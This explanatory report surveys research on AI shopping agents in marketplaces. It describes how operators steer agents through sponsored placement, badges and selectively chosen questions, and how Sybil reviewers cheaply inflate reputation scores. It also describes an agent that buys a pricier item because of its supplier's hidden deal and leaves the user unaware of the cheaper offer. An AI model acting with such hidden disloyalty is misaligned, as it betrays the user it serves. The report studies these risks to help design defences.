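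However, extra reasoning no longer helped when the catalogue was much larger. With 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at the high setting found the best product in 90% of control runs and in none of 50 steered runs. In both versions, the best product was missing from the first page and the agent could sort and filter. With steering, the agent bought something acceptable from the first page every time.

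These results measure how susceptible agents are when the operator's interest conflicts with the buyer's, but not how often that happens. The promoted products never include the best one. Six products drawn at random from all 70 would include it only about one time in twelve, so the exclusion alone changes little. More importantly, a real operator doesn't promote at random. One that ranks sellers by past customers' satisfaction will often promote a good one. If interests conflicted in one job in five and steering made no difference in the rest, agents would pick the best product about 66% of the time, compared with 78.6% without steering. Nobody has measured how often interests conflict in real agent marketplaces. The benchmark also leaves out fake reviews, false discounts and other deceptive methods, so a dishonest marketplace could do buyers more harm than these results show.

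### A "sponsored" label and a sponsored position

An earlier study seems to point the other way. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that a "sponsored" label makes agents less likely to buy a product. Its simulator, ACES, shows an agent eight products in two rows of four and asks it to pick a good one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the positions, labels, prices and ratings to estimate each one's effect separately. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the label lowers that rate to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

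Those figures hold position fixed, but sponsors pay for a better position. All three models were more likely to choose items in the top row. In the fitted model, the boost from the top row is about nine times the size of the label's penalty for Claude Sonnet 4, four times for GPT-4.1 and only 1.3 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A sponsored slot has both effects, and the boost from position usually outweighs the label's penalty. This is consistent with the large effect of sponsored placement in CAVEAT, where sponsored items had both the label and a better position.

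When Allouah and colleagues gave the models a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page, as a marketplace might through an API, products near the top still had a large advantage. Telling the agent to ignore position barely helped. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the bias isn't stable.

The two studies differ more on badges. In ACES, an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised the same 10% to between 20% and 43%, while in CAVEAT, badges and prominent ratings reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's correct purchases by only two in 60. The models are about a year apart, but the tasks probably explain part of the gap. The CAVEAT agent had exact criteria, whereas the ACES agent had no particular requirements, so a badge was one of the few reasons to prefer any product. When the researchers told the ACES agent to put price first, the badge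 had much less effect. A first agent that knows only that the manufacturer wants "a good translator" is closer to the ACES case.

### Which questions the buyer has to answer

Some marketplaces ask what the buyer needs before they recommend anything, and the operator can influence the choice through the questions it picks, without changing the ranking. Suppose two translation agents deliver equally fast, but one is better with technical diagrams and the other deletes customers' files after the job. The marketplace asks whether diagrams or speed matters more, the manufacturer's agent truthfully answers "diagrams", and the marketplace recommends the agent that is better with them. The manufacturer cares most about confidentiality, but the marketplace didn't ask about it.

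Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with pairs of simulated products and buyers with preset preferences. A language model asked the buyer a single question. In a separate step, the same model made a recommendation from the product data, the question and the answer, without information about which product was sponsored. With a neutral question, it chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. Telling the questioner that the platform would profit from the sponsored product, but that it should stay helpful, didn't change the choices. Instructing it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's raised the share to 70%. Twelve buyers ended up worse off than with the neutral question, and none ended up better off.

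The harmful version followed explicit instructions, and all the cases share one simple template, so the experiment is weak evidence of what real platforms do. It does show that checking the final answer can miss the problem. A model acting as judge reviewed 20 of the manipulated conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the buyer had said. A separate check of whether the question had covered the real trade-off flagged all 20.

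Even without a sponsor, an operator can have an interest in how many questions it asks. Guo and colleagues describe a model by Kumar and others (2026) in which a platform that wants as many sales as possible may ask few questions. A platform that earns commission may ask more, because sellers charge higher prices when buyers are better matched. Those higher prices can cancel what buyers gain from the better match.

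### When searching more marketplaces helps

Competition between operators may not protect the first agent from being steered, even when it can compare several. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a model in which a user's agent sends each request to several platforms, and each platform offers an item and describes how well it fits. Platforms face no penalty for exaggerating, and the agent learns an item's true value only if the user takes it. If the agent believes the descriptions, every platform can claim a perfect fit and none gains by claiming less. The agent then picks at random among identical claims, so its expected result is that of the average platform rather than the best.

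The agent does better if it records how much each platform has exaggerated and subtracts that from the platform's next claim. Its average loss per purchase, compared with honest descriptions, is then at most nΨ/T + δ/(2ν). Here n is the number of platforms, T is the number of purchases, δ is how much a platform's exaggeration can vary, and ν is how random the agent's choices are. Ψ depends on ν and on how quickly the agent updates its records. The first term shrinks as the agent makes more purchases but grows with each new platform. The second remains as long as platforms keep changing how much they exaggerate.

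In one cautionary example, twenty platforms all claim to be perfect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the user's usual platform is worth 0.6, another is worth 1, and the other eighteen are worth 0. Even if one purchase is enough to reveal a platform's true worth, the user averages at most 0.16 over the first ten purchases, compared with 0.6 from staying with the usual platform.

Simulations gave mixed results. In an artificial market, users whose agents kept such records ended up 0.048 better off on average than if they had stayed with one platform. But they were still behind after 64 purchases, and about a third were still worse off after 4,096. In a market built from Amazon product data, the main test showed no clear gain or loss, although the records reduced the harm from exaggeration.

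Wider access also changes prices. In a model by Guo and colleagues, sellers set the prices. If the platform hosts the best and the worst of three products, both sellers charge less once an AI assistant can also recommend the middle one. If the platform hosts the best and the middle one, an agent that chooses for the buyer can push both prices up because it gives full weight to differences in quality. People in the model underrate those differences, which holds prices down.

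The manufacturer's main obstacle is that it has almost no record to learn from, because it wants only one translation and can't easily tell whether the German is good. The company that supplies its first agent could pool the experience of many customers, but that would help only if the company is impartial.

### Deals on the buyer's own side

Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* describes an "agentic loyalty problem." A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty of loyalty.

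In the manufacturer's case, the deal could be with a marketplace. The first agent might search only that marketplace, compare the translation agents there fairly, and report the comparison accurately. The manufacturer would see a careful shortlist and have no reason to ask about listings elsewhere.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles the advertising policies that suppliers of AI assistants had published as of May 2026. OpenAI showed labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers on its free and cheapest plans and said the ads didn't influence the answers. Perplexity's policy barred advertisers from paying to appear among its related products. Anthropic promised that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers wouldn't influence its responses. Meta reserved the right to use conversations with its AI to personalise ads on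 its other services.

Most of these policies concern ads that a user can see. Qiu and Mei also list less visible kinds of influence, such as how an assistant frames the options, which actions it takes, and what its users come to prefer over time. Sending a search to one marketplace and skipping another falls under actions, and a label on an ad wouldn't reveal it. Qiu and Mei measure commercial influence by comparing the probability that the same system picks a product with and without the commercial intervention. The supplier could run that comparison, but the manufacturer can't, because it has no copy of the first agent without the deal.

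### Whether an operator can keep outside agents out

A marketplace operator that loses money when outside agents shop around may try to exclude them. The main test so far is the lawsuit Amazon filed in November 2025 against Perplexity, whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon had launched its own shopping agents in 2025.

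In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant, Comet, out of Amazon accounts, under federal and Californian laws against hacking. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that those laws apply to whoever accesses a computer, and that the user is the one accessing Amazon. Comet runs on the user's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September it left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

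The ruling concerns only a preliminary order, and the case has gone back to the district court. A court might rule differently on a first agent that runs on its supplier's servers and contacts the marketplace directly. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send the short piece of text that would have identified its assistant as an AI agent. An operator that can recognise agents can block them, and could presumably also show them a different ranking from the one people see.

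The EU requires platforms to disclose the main factors behind their rankings, including whether payment plays a part, as the European Commission explained in guidance from March 2020. The manufacturer could learn from such a disclosure that commission affects the order, but not which translation agent had moved up in this search or what the better one would have cost.

### What the first agent can do about it

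The first agent can write down what the manufacturer asked for before it looks at any listing, because it may otherwise add priorities of its own. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol two equally important preferences and changed only the order in which the request mentioned them. Of the products it inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. A fixed list also makes a marketplace's questions less risky, because the first agent can state all its criteria without waiting to be asked about them.

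An agent needs more than a list of criteria, though. The researchers built a decision procedure with two parts: a written specification that stays fixed during the search, and a check before buying, in which the agent must show that it has covered the available options and that no missing fact could change the choice. In the catalogue of 2,112 products, the full procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 0% to 80%. The specification alone reached 6.7%, and the check alone reached 66.7%. Putting the same advice in the agent's instructions, without either tool, reached 13.3%. Each variant ran only about 15 times, but the differences are large. The procedure also raised the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra from 11.7% to 66.7% in the general shop. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, reached only 4.2% with the procedure, and 22.9% after extra training.

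The first agent should also avoid reading results in the operator's order. It can sort by total price for the whole manual, including diagrams and any compulsory extras, and read every listing that meets the requirements. If it can download the listings, it could remove the badges and shuffle the listings before the model compares them. A listing's position might still sway the model, but neither the operator nor a sponsor would decide which sellers benefit from that.

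The first agent should also be somewhat wary of sellers' descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features, and the product's market share rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was buying. Where possible, the agent should compare prices, deadlines and deletion policies instead.

Searching two or three marketplaces protects against an operator that leaves out good translation agents, which sorting the results can't fix. The manufacturer should name at least one of the marketplaces itself, in case its supplier has a deal with another. The searches don't need to mention the tender or the product.

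In the tests, the full decision procedure took about 2.6 times as long as an ordinary search. The extra time matters little on a $2,000 job but is probably too much for a two-cent data query.

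## Choosing a provider by its reputation score

Once the first agent has a list of translation agents that meet its requirements, it still has to guess which will do the job well. To help with this, marketplaces often offer a *reputation score*, a number that sums up past feedback on an agent. How much the number helps depends on who gave the feedback, when they gave it, and what they knew about the work at the time.

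### What the rater could see

Suppose a marketplace has 200 translation agents, half of them good, and the first agent considers only those above a certain score. If 95% of the good agents and 85% of the bad ones pass, an agent that passes has a 95/180 chance of being good, or about 53%, compared with 50% without the score. A failing score is more informative, since only 5 of the 20 agents that fail are good, but it rules out only one agent in ten.

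The first agent learns more from individual ratings than from a single pass mark if each rating adds new information. Suppose customers independently approve of 95% of a good agent's jobs and 85% of a bad agent's. If the first agent has 25 ratings per agent and judges an agent good when it has at most two complaints, it will be right about 81% of the time. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) report higher accuracy in *Learning from Online Ratings*. In their model, fitted to eBay data and a survey, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with a probability above 95%, even though the ratings are biased.

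Ratings in a delegation chain usually come from the next agent up, which may not be able to judge the work as an eBay buyer can judge a camera. Tomašev and colleagues propose recording, for every job, whether the provider finished it, met the deadline and kept to the constraints, along with the quality as judged by the delegator. The translation agent, which delegates the terminology check, can see that a list of terms came back on time and in the right format. The manufacturer's agent can see that the German file is complete, and it may post its rating seconds later, but the manufacturer finds out only after some weeks whether the tender's German readers could follow the manual. If good and bad translators deliver equally punctual and tidy files, even a thousand such ratings leave the manufacturer's agent with a 50% chance of choosing a good one.

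An agent in the middle of a chain also has a reason to rate its provider generously. If the translation agent publicly complains about the terminology company, its own customers learn that their manuals may contain wrong terms.

### Honest raters and rising scores

People on online marketplaces give generous ratings even without a chain. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) studied a marketplace where scores had risen so far that many sellers had top scores. Customers had become more satisfied, but at least 35–45% of the rise came from raters applying lower standards, which is called *rating inflation*. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) later found rising ratings in five marketplaces.

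One explanation for inflated scores is that a bad rating harms the seller, which most raters would rather avoid. As more raters hold back, future customers start to read a merely good rating as a warning, so giving one does the seller more harm. When one marketplace introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public. This inflation is hard to prevent by design, because ratings must be able to hurt sellers in order to discipline them.

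Some dissatisfied customers leave no feedback, so Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, measured eBay sellers by the share of all their transactions that received positive feedback. Chicago Booth gives an example of two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. The usual score is 99% for both, but one made 120 sales and the other 150, so their shares of positive transactions are about 83% and 66%. Nosko and Tadelis reported benefits from an experiment that moved better sellers up in eBay's search results. Silence may be a weaker sign of dissatisfaction among AI agents, since an agent that never rates anyone may lack an instruction to do so.

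AI raters may give sellers low scores without reluctance, but some are stricter than others. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared the scores that models and human reviewers gave to research papers. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored two sets of papers about half a point lower than people did. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents graded one another's answers, and those that received higher grades tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.69), though this doesn't show that the strict graders were more accurate. These differences suggest that a translation agent's score could depend on which models its past customers used. A marketplace could correct for some of this by comparing each rating with the same rater's average.

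### An open registry full of false reviewers

ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains, lets anyone rate an agent, whereas the raters discussed so far were real customers. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. An owner registers an agent in an identity registry and links a file that describes the agent and its services. The identity is a token that the owner can sell, and the agent's feedback stays with the token.

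Other users post feedback to a reputation registry. Each record contains a number, tags that identify what the number measures, and optionally a link to evidence such as a proof of payment. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators. The registry doesn't store an overall score, so anyone who wants one chooses which reviewers and tags to include and gets an average. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but that registry wasn't yet running on the main networks during the study.

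Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
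| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's average to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study's abstract describes the services in the second row as live, but the count is based on what each file declares, so some may not have worked.

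*Sybil identities* are accounts run by one party that pose as independent users. Xiong and colleagues looked for them by tracing which wallet first funded each reviewer's wallet, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder doesn't prove fraud, because an exchange or a platform might fund the wallets of unrelated customers, but the behaviour of some groups is hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback there. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction.

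Without the flagged feedback, only about 6,000 of the 173,473 registered agents have any rating. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so false reviewers don't always favour the agents they rate.

Faking a score is cheap because the registry returns a plain average. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, it needs n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) extra ratings of 100 to reach a target τ. With ten ratings averaging 80, it takes ten more to reach 90, which costs about 2.7 cents on Base. The median agent needs only one. The registry also doesn't limit the size of ratings, so one extreme rating can move any average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Among agents on Base whose payments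 the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the median manipulation.

Even the unflagged ratings are hard to interpret. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of feedback records include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Some reviewers entered revenue in dollars where others entered a rating, and under the tag "review" some rated out of 5 and others out of 100. For 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, their scores on the two chains were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

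The standard's specification warns against averaging all reviewers' scores and relies on outside services to filter reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating system envisaged in the specification didn't exist yet. They recommend that the registry fix a scale for each tag, replace the average with a median or something similar, require evidence of a real transaction, and limit the influence of each funder instead of each account.

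### A good score as something to cash in

An owner can also earn a good score honestly and then cheat. *Tempting the Agent* models an owner who can either keep working well or take customers' money once and start again under a new identity. Suppose a well-rated translation agent makes a profit of $500 a week, and a new identity would need four weeks to attract the same business. Cheating would then cost the owner about $2,000 in lost profit, plus the price of the new identity. If customers have prepaid $3,000, cheating is profitable, but it would not be if rebuilding took ten weeks, because the lost profit would rise to about $5,000.

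A better score increases the owner's future profits, but it also brings in more money to steal. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how long the owner takes to regain trust under a new identity, and buying ratings for a fraction of a cent each could shorten that time considerably. The model also includes a deposit that the owner loses after cheating. The deposit makes cheating less attractive but honest work more expensive, so an honest owner may put less effort into quality.

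### Ratings from payments

Because reviews are easy to invent, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, instead calculate ratings from payments that agents have made. Their paper, *Anduin*, covers 66 million x402 payments over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. Simply counting a provider's customers or payments wouldn't work, because its owner can cheaply inflate both by paying itself through other wallets.

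Anduin starts from the providers that a buying agent already pays. Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to a document converter. Two other customers of that converter have also paid a translation agent that the buyer has never used. One paid $8 to each provider, and the other paid $1 to each. Anduin treats the payments as pipes whose capacity is the amount paid, and calculates how much can flow from the buyer through the converter and its other customers to the translation agent. The rating is 4, because the first pipe can carry only that much. A second version gives each of the other customers its own copy of the first pipe, which makes the rating 4 + 1 = 5. A third version pools the two copies, so the customer who spent more can use more of the capacity, and the rating is 8.

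To fake such a rating, a dishonest owner can create any number of customers, but they have to buy from providers that the first agent really uses. Payments among the owner's own wallets don't raise the rating. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three versions, an owner who spends m dollars on purchases from those providers can't get a rating above m.

The test of the ratings covered 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time, each with about 381 candidates on average. The pooled version put the buyer's actual choice in first place in 22.8% of cases. Counting the customers that the buyer and the candidate have in common did about as well, at 23.2%, while counting all of a candidate's customers did so in only 3.7%. The pooled version is more expensive to attack. An attacker would have to spend $8,259 to rank first for all 813 buyers, or 20% of everything those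 buyers had spent, compared with $358 for the count of common customers. However, fooling the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost only $291, an amount that an owner trying to win a $2,000 translation job might find worth paying.

The test measures what buyers chose next, and nobody checked whether they got good work. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the dishonest provider. A translation agent that delivers tidy but faulty German does have honest customers, and in Anduin every payment from them raises its rating, even if they never come back. Buyers paid only once in 51% of the buyer–provider pairs. Counting the different days on which a buyer paid predicted the next choice slightly better (25.5%) and should reflect satisfaction more closely. It still wouldn't help much with tender manuals, which a customer may need translated only once a year.

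Anduin can't rate providers for a buyer with no purchase history. A buyer with a history of two-cent data queries does get ratings, but they come from other data buyers, who may know little about translators.

### A limit on what false identities can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses similar paths to limit how much money buyers can lose. Each agent trusts others up to a set dollar amount. If the first agent trusts the document converter for $300, and the converter trusts the translation agent for $200, the first agent can pay the translation agent up to $200 by this route. A $200 payment goes through immediately and reserves $200 of trust along the path, so nobody else can rely on that trust in the meantime. Positive feedback releases the reserved trust and adds $200 of direct trust from the first agent to the translation agent. Negative feedback destroys the reserved trust.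 If no feedback arrives before a deadline, the system releases the reserved trust without adding any direct trust.

Dishonest agents can never collectively hold more in unresolved payments than the trust honest agents have extended to them. Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 false identities to their test networks, and the limit stayed the same. The same identities could have received 10,000 times as much under two simple rules that let payments grow with a global reputation score.

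The protection costs about 4 to 21 cents for a common payment, but it also blocks honest trade. In a network of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions, only half of 100 test payments, each worth at most about $12, went through under the loosest settings. Forty-four failed because no route between buyer and seller had enough trust. In denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through. A $2,000 payment for a manual would probably fail in the Ethereum-based network.

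The system is weakest where a fault takes time to show. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if buyers don't notice a failure before the deadline, the released trust lets the same provider cause losses repeatedly. Early positive feedback is worse. In the example above, if the first agent gives positive feedback as soon as a complete German file arrives, it can then pay the translation agent $400, half directly and half through the converter. Each side can give feedback only once per payment, so the manufacturer can't correct the record when a German reader finds a wrong safety warning three weeks later.

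### Rankings by who calls whom

Another approach ranks agents by their connections. Fetch.ai added such a ranking to its Agentverse marketplace in April 2025. According to the company's *Introducing AgentRank* (2025), the method adapts PageRank, which ranks a web page by the pages that link to it. An agent's AgentRank rises when many other agents send it messages, especially agents that rank highly themselves. Fetch.ai updates the ranking daily from the last 30 days of messages, excluding those between agents with the same owner. This filter can miss messages involving agents that run outside Agentverse and aren't registered there, because Fetch.ai doesn't know who owns them.

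AgentRank measures how central an agent is in the network, so a message that places an order counts the same as one that complains about the result. It is only one part of Agentverse's search ranking. Agentverse's *Agents Ranking* lists others, including positive feedback and completed tasks, but also a web domain, a logo and a well-written description. An agent may lose a few points if its description isn't in English. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes combining how often other agents call an agent with how good its results are, but someone still has to judge the results.

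Popularity can be almost unrelated to quality. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents' average grades were almost uncorrelated with their upvotes (0.03) and their karma, the platform's own score (0.02). Moltbook isn't a marketplace, and the grades came from a model, although a second model gave mostly similar grades.

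### What a better score would record

Chard and colleagues also built a rating service called Cairn, whose scores stay closer to 0.5 than a plain average would when an agent has few ratings. For n recent ratings between 0 and 1 that add up to s, Cairn computes μ = (1 + s)/(2 + n) and a confidence c = n/(n + 3). The score is cμ + (1 − c)/2. An agent without ratings starts at 0.5. One rating of 0 lowers its score only to 0.46, while twenty ratings of 1 raise it to about 0.90. In simulations with honest raters, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.02 of their true success rates on average. The scores were no longer reliable once dishonest raters formed a majority, and on Base the flagged reviewers supplied more than nine tenths of the feedback.

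Old ratings lose half their weight every three days. That suits a data service that thousands of agents use daily, but the score of a translator with twenty perfect ratings would fall back to about 0.50 after three weeks without new ones. A warning from the manufacturer would lose weight just as fast.

Cairn also shows a problem with hiring only providers above a score threshold. When the simulated agents picked providers at random, the ratings exposed nearly every liar. When they hired only providers with at least a middling score and some confidence in that score, detection almost completely failed (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1), because providers below the threshold got no more work and so no more ratings. A marketplace probably needs some customers to try unproven providers on small jobs.

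Several proposals would record more about each job. *AgentReputation* (2026) keeps separate scores for different types of task and gives more weight to thoroughly verified work. In its example, an agent with 500 debugging jobs and a 92% success rate doesn't automatically qualify for a security audit. Likewise, having translated two hundred brochures is little evidence that an agent can translate safety warnings for pumps. *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (2026), a draft internet standard, would record success, failure or a quality score for every delegation, also by type of task.

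For the manual, a useful record would include the type of text, whether the buyer really paid, and what the rater checked. A rating based on whether the file opened should count very differently from one based on a German engineer's reading of chapter four. The record would also include jobs that nobody rated, as Nosko and Tadelis's measure does. Most importantly, it would let the originating principal add a second rating weeks after the first agent's. That rating should cover the translation itself rather than the outcome of the tender, since the manufacturer could lose on price even with a perfect manual.

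Late ratings create their own problems. If the terminology company caused the mistake, the rating should apply to it too, but the manufacturer may not know that the company exists. A public record could also reveal that the manufacturer had a manual translated into German shortly before a tender, so publication would have to wait until the bids are in.

No study seems to have compared agents' reputation scores with what the originating principals eventually got. Xiong and colleagues leave the losses from false scores to future research, Ramji and colleagues predict purchases, and Zhang and colleagues limit exposure without measuring quality. A fairly simple direct test would be to have German engineers grade a few hundred delivered translations without seeing the scores, then check whether the agents with higher scores had done better work.

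## Deciding what to tell the hired agent

After the first agent picks a translation agent, it has to write a brief. A translator that knows about the tender can choose the terms the German evaluators expect, and can point out if a section they will look for is missing. But the translation agent's owner can use the same knowledge against the manufacturer, by raising the price for a customer in a hurry, selling the information to a rival bidder, or passing it to a sister company that makes pumps and might bid too.

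### Requirements, price facts and purpose

The manufacturer knows three kinds of things about the job. The first is requirements that affect the work, such as the language, the readers' expertise and the delivery date. The second is facts that affect only the price, such as the $2,000 limit and the damage a late delivery would do. The third is the purpose, winning the tender, which explains the other two.

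A hired agent has to know its deadline, but it can also use the deadline to judge how much to charge. The translation agent needs to know that the text is due on Friday at noon. It doesn't need to know that bids close that evening or that the manufacturer has no second chance.

The first agent can often replace the purpose with the requirements that follow from it. *MNC* (2026) gives a scheduling example, in which a coordinator needs a time when everyone can meet, but not the reason someone is unavailable. For the manual, the replacements might look like this:

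| What the manufacturer knows | What the brief says |
| --- | --- |
| German engineers will score the bid | Write for specialist engineers, in formal German |
| Bids close on Friday evening | Deliver by Friday at noon |
| The budget is $2,000 | Nothing |
| The tender is secret | Confidential, also for anyone you hire |

This works only for requirements that the manufacturer can foresee. If the evaluators expect maintenance intervals in a separate table and nobody at the manufacturer knows that, only a translator that has heard about the tender could mention the requirement. The manual also reveals part of its purpose, because a German manual for an unreleased pump suggests a German customer. Dividing the text among several providers can hide more.

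### What each brief is worth

Suppose a usable translation is worth $2,000, and the manufacturer pays the agreed price whatever the result, since it can't judge the German in time. With invented but plausible figures, the three possible briefs compare as follows:

| Brief | Chance of usable work | Price | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text and nothing else | 60% | $1,000 | $1,200 − $1,000 = $200 |
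| Everything, including the tender | 90% | $1,400 | $1,800 − $1,400 = $400 |
| The requirements without the reason | 85% | $1,100 | $1,700 − $1,100 = $600 |

Telling the hired agent everything instead of nothing raises the chance of usable work by 30 percentage points, which is worth $600. Full disclosure is therefore better than saying nothing if it adds less than $600 to the $1,000 price. But the first agent can also state the requirements without the reason for them. Adding the reason raises the chance by only 5 more points, worth $100, so full disclosure is the better choice only if it costs less than $1,200, which is $100 above the price for the requirements brief. In the example, it costs $300 more than that brief.

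How the manufacturer pays also matters. If it paid the same prices but only for usable work, saying nothing would bring more than telling everything ($600 versus $540), and the requirements brief would still be best at $765.

These figures leave out the harm from a leak, which could easily be the largest item. If the tender would bring a profit of $50,000, and full disclosure adds one percentage point to the risk of losing it through a leak, the expected cost is $500. That would turn the $400 gain from full disclosure into a loss of $100.

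The size of the price rise depends on how well the other side uses what it learns. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales against a scripted counterparty. A simple rule-based agent got 70% of the best achievable gain for its principal. When Liu added one sentence that stated the principal's limit, the gain fell to zero, because the script then offers that limit and never improves on it. In a similar test with two language models, the sentence reduced the gain by about 30% of the best achievable gain. That figure covers only the cases where both versions reached a deal and the model hadn't already revealed the limit itself.

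Liu calls the script harsher than current AI counterparties, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) also found this weakness. But the translation agent's owner can easily correct it by adding a pricing rule outside the model.

### Showing a secret before there is a contract

The owner of a translation agent may want to see the manual before quoting a price. If five owners read it and only one gets the job, the other four still know what it says. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar paradox in 1962 for people who sell information. A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth without learning it, but after learning it has no need to pay. Here the customer holds the secret instead of the seller, but the difficulty is the same because the customer can't take back what the owners have read.

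Unlike a person, an AI agent can be made to forget. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer and seller of an invention each send an agent into a *trusted execution environment*, sealed hardware that runs a program without letting outsiders read its data. The seller's agent reveals the invention and the buyer's agent inspects it. If they agree on a price, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If they don't, it deletes the whole session.

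In their model, suppose an invention is worth $1,000 with an investor's help and $400 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals, so the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the $400. In the sealed hardware, the inventor can safely reveal everything, and the two agents split the extra $600 equally, leaving the inventor with $700 and the investor with $300.

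The theorem holds only if the secret isn't worth stealing. To make theft harder, the parties can split the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. If each provider's breach has a chance p of detection and a caught provider loses C, the secret is safe up to a value of

kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With a penalty of $10,000 and a 50% chance of detection, one provider can protect a secret worth $10,000, while a scheme that takes three colluding providers to break can protect one worth $210,000. An inventor with a more valuable secret should reveal only part of it.

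The agents must also be able to judge what they see. Stephenson and colleagues allow for mistakes about the price and show that a budget cap for the buyer's agent and a minimum price for the seller's contain most of the damage. However, they assume that mistakes don't grow with the complexity of the invention. They also acknowledge that real hardware of this kind has had vulnerabilities, which would defeat its purpose.

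The idea works well for getting quotes on the manual. Five translation agents could read it inside sealed hardware, quote their prices and then forget what they read. Doing the translation this way is harder, because in the original scheme a successful deal releases the secret. To keep the manual secret, the winning agent would also have to translate inside the hardware and release only the German file. No human reviewer could then look at the text, and the terminology company's agent would have to work inside the hardware as well.

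The manufacturer could instead prove a few facts about the manual cryptographically without showing it. Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with such proofs. First, the other side may not know what to ask. Something that provably lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel sounds like a forklift, but it could be an elephant. Second, the proven fact may itself be the secret, since a rival might need to know only that the new pump reaches a certain pressure.

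Sealed hardware also helps only if the first agent can tell when it is inside. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models answer a buyer's questions about an invention and scored how much they disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the instructions said the setting was not secure and 0.45 when they said it was. A hardware check that passed raised the average only to 0.47, while one that failed cut it to 0.09.

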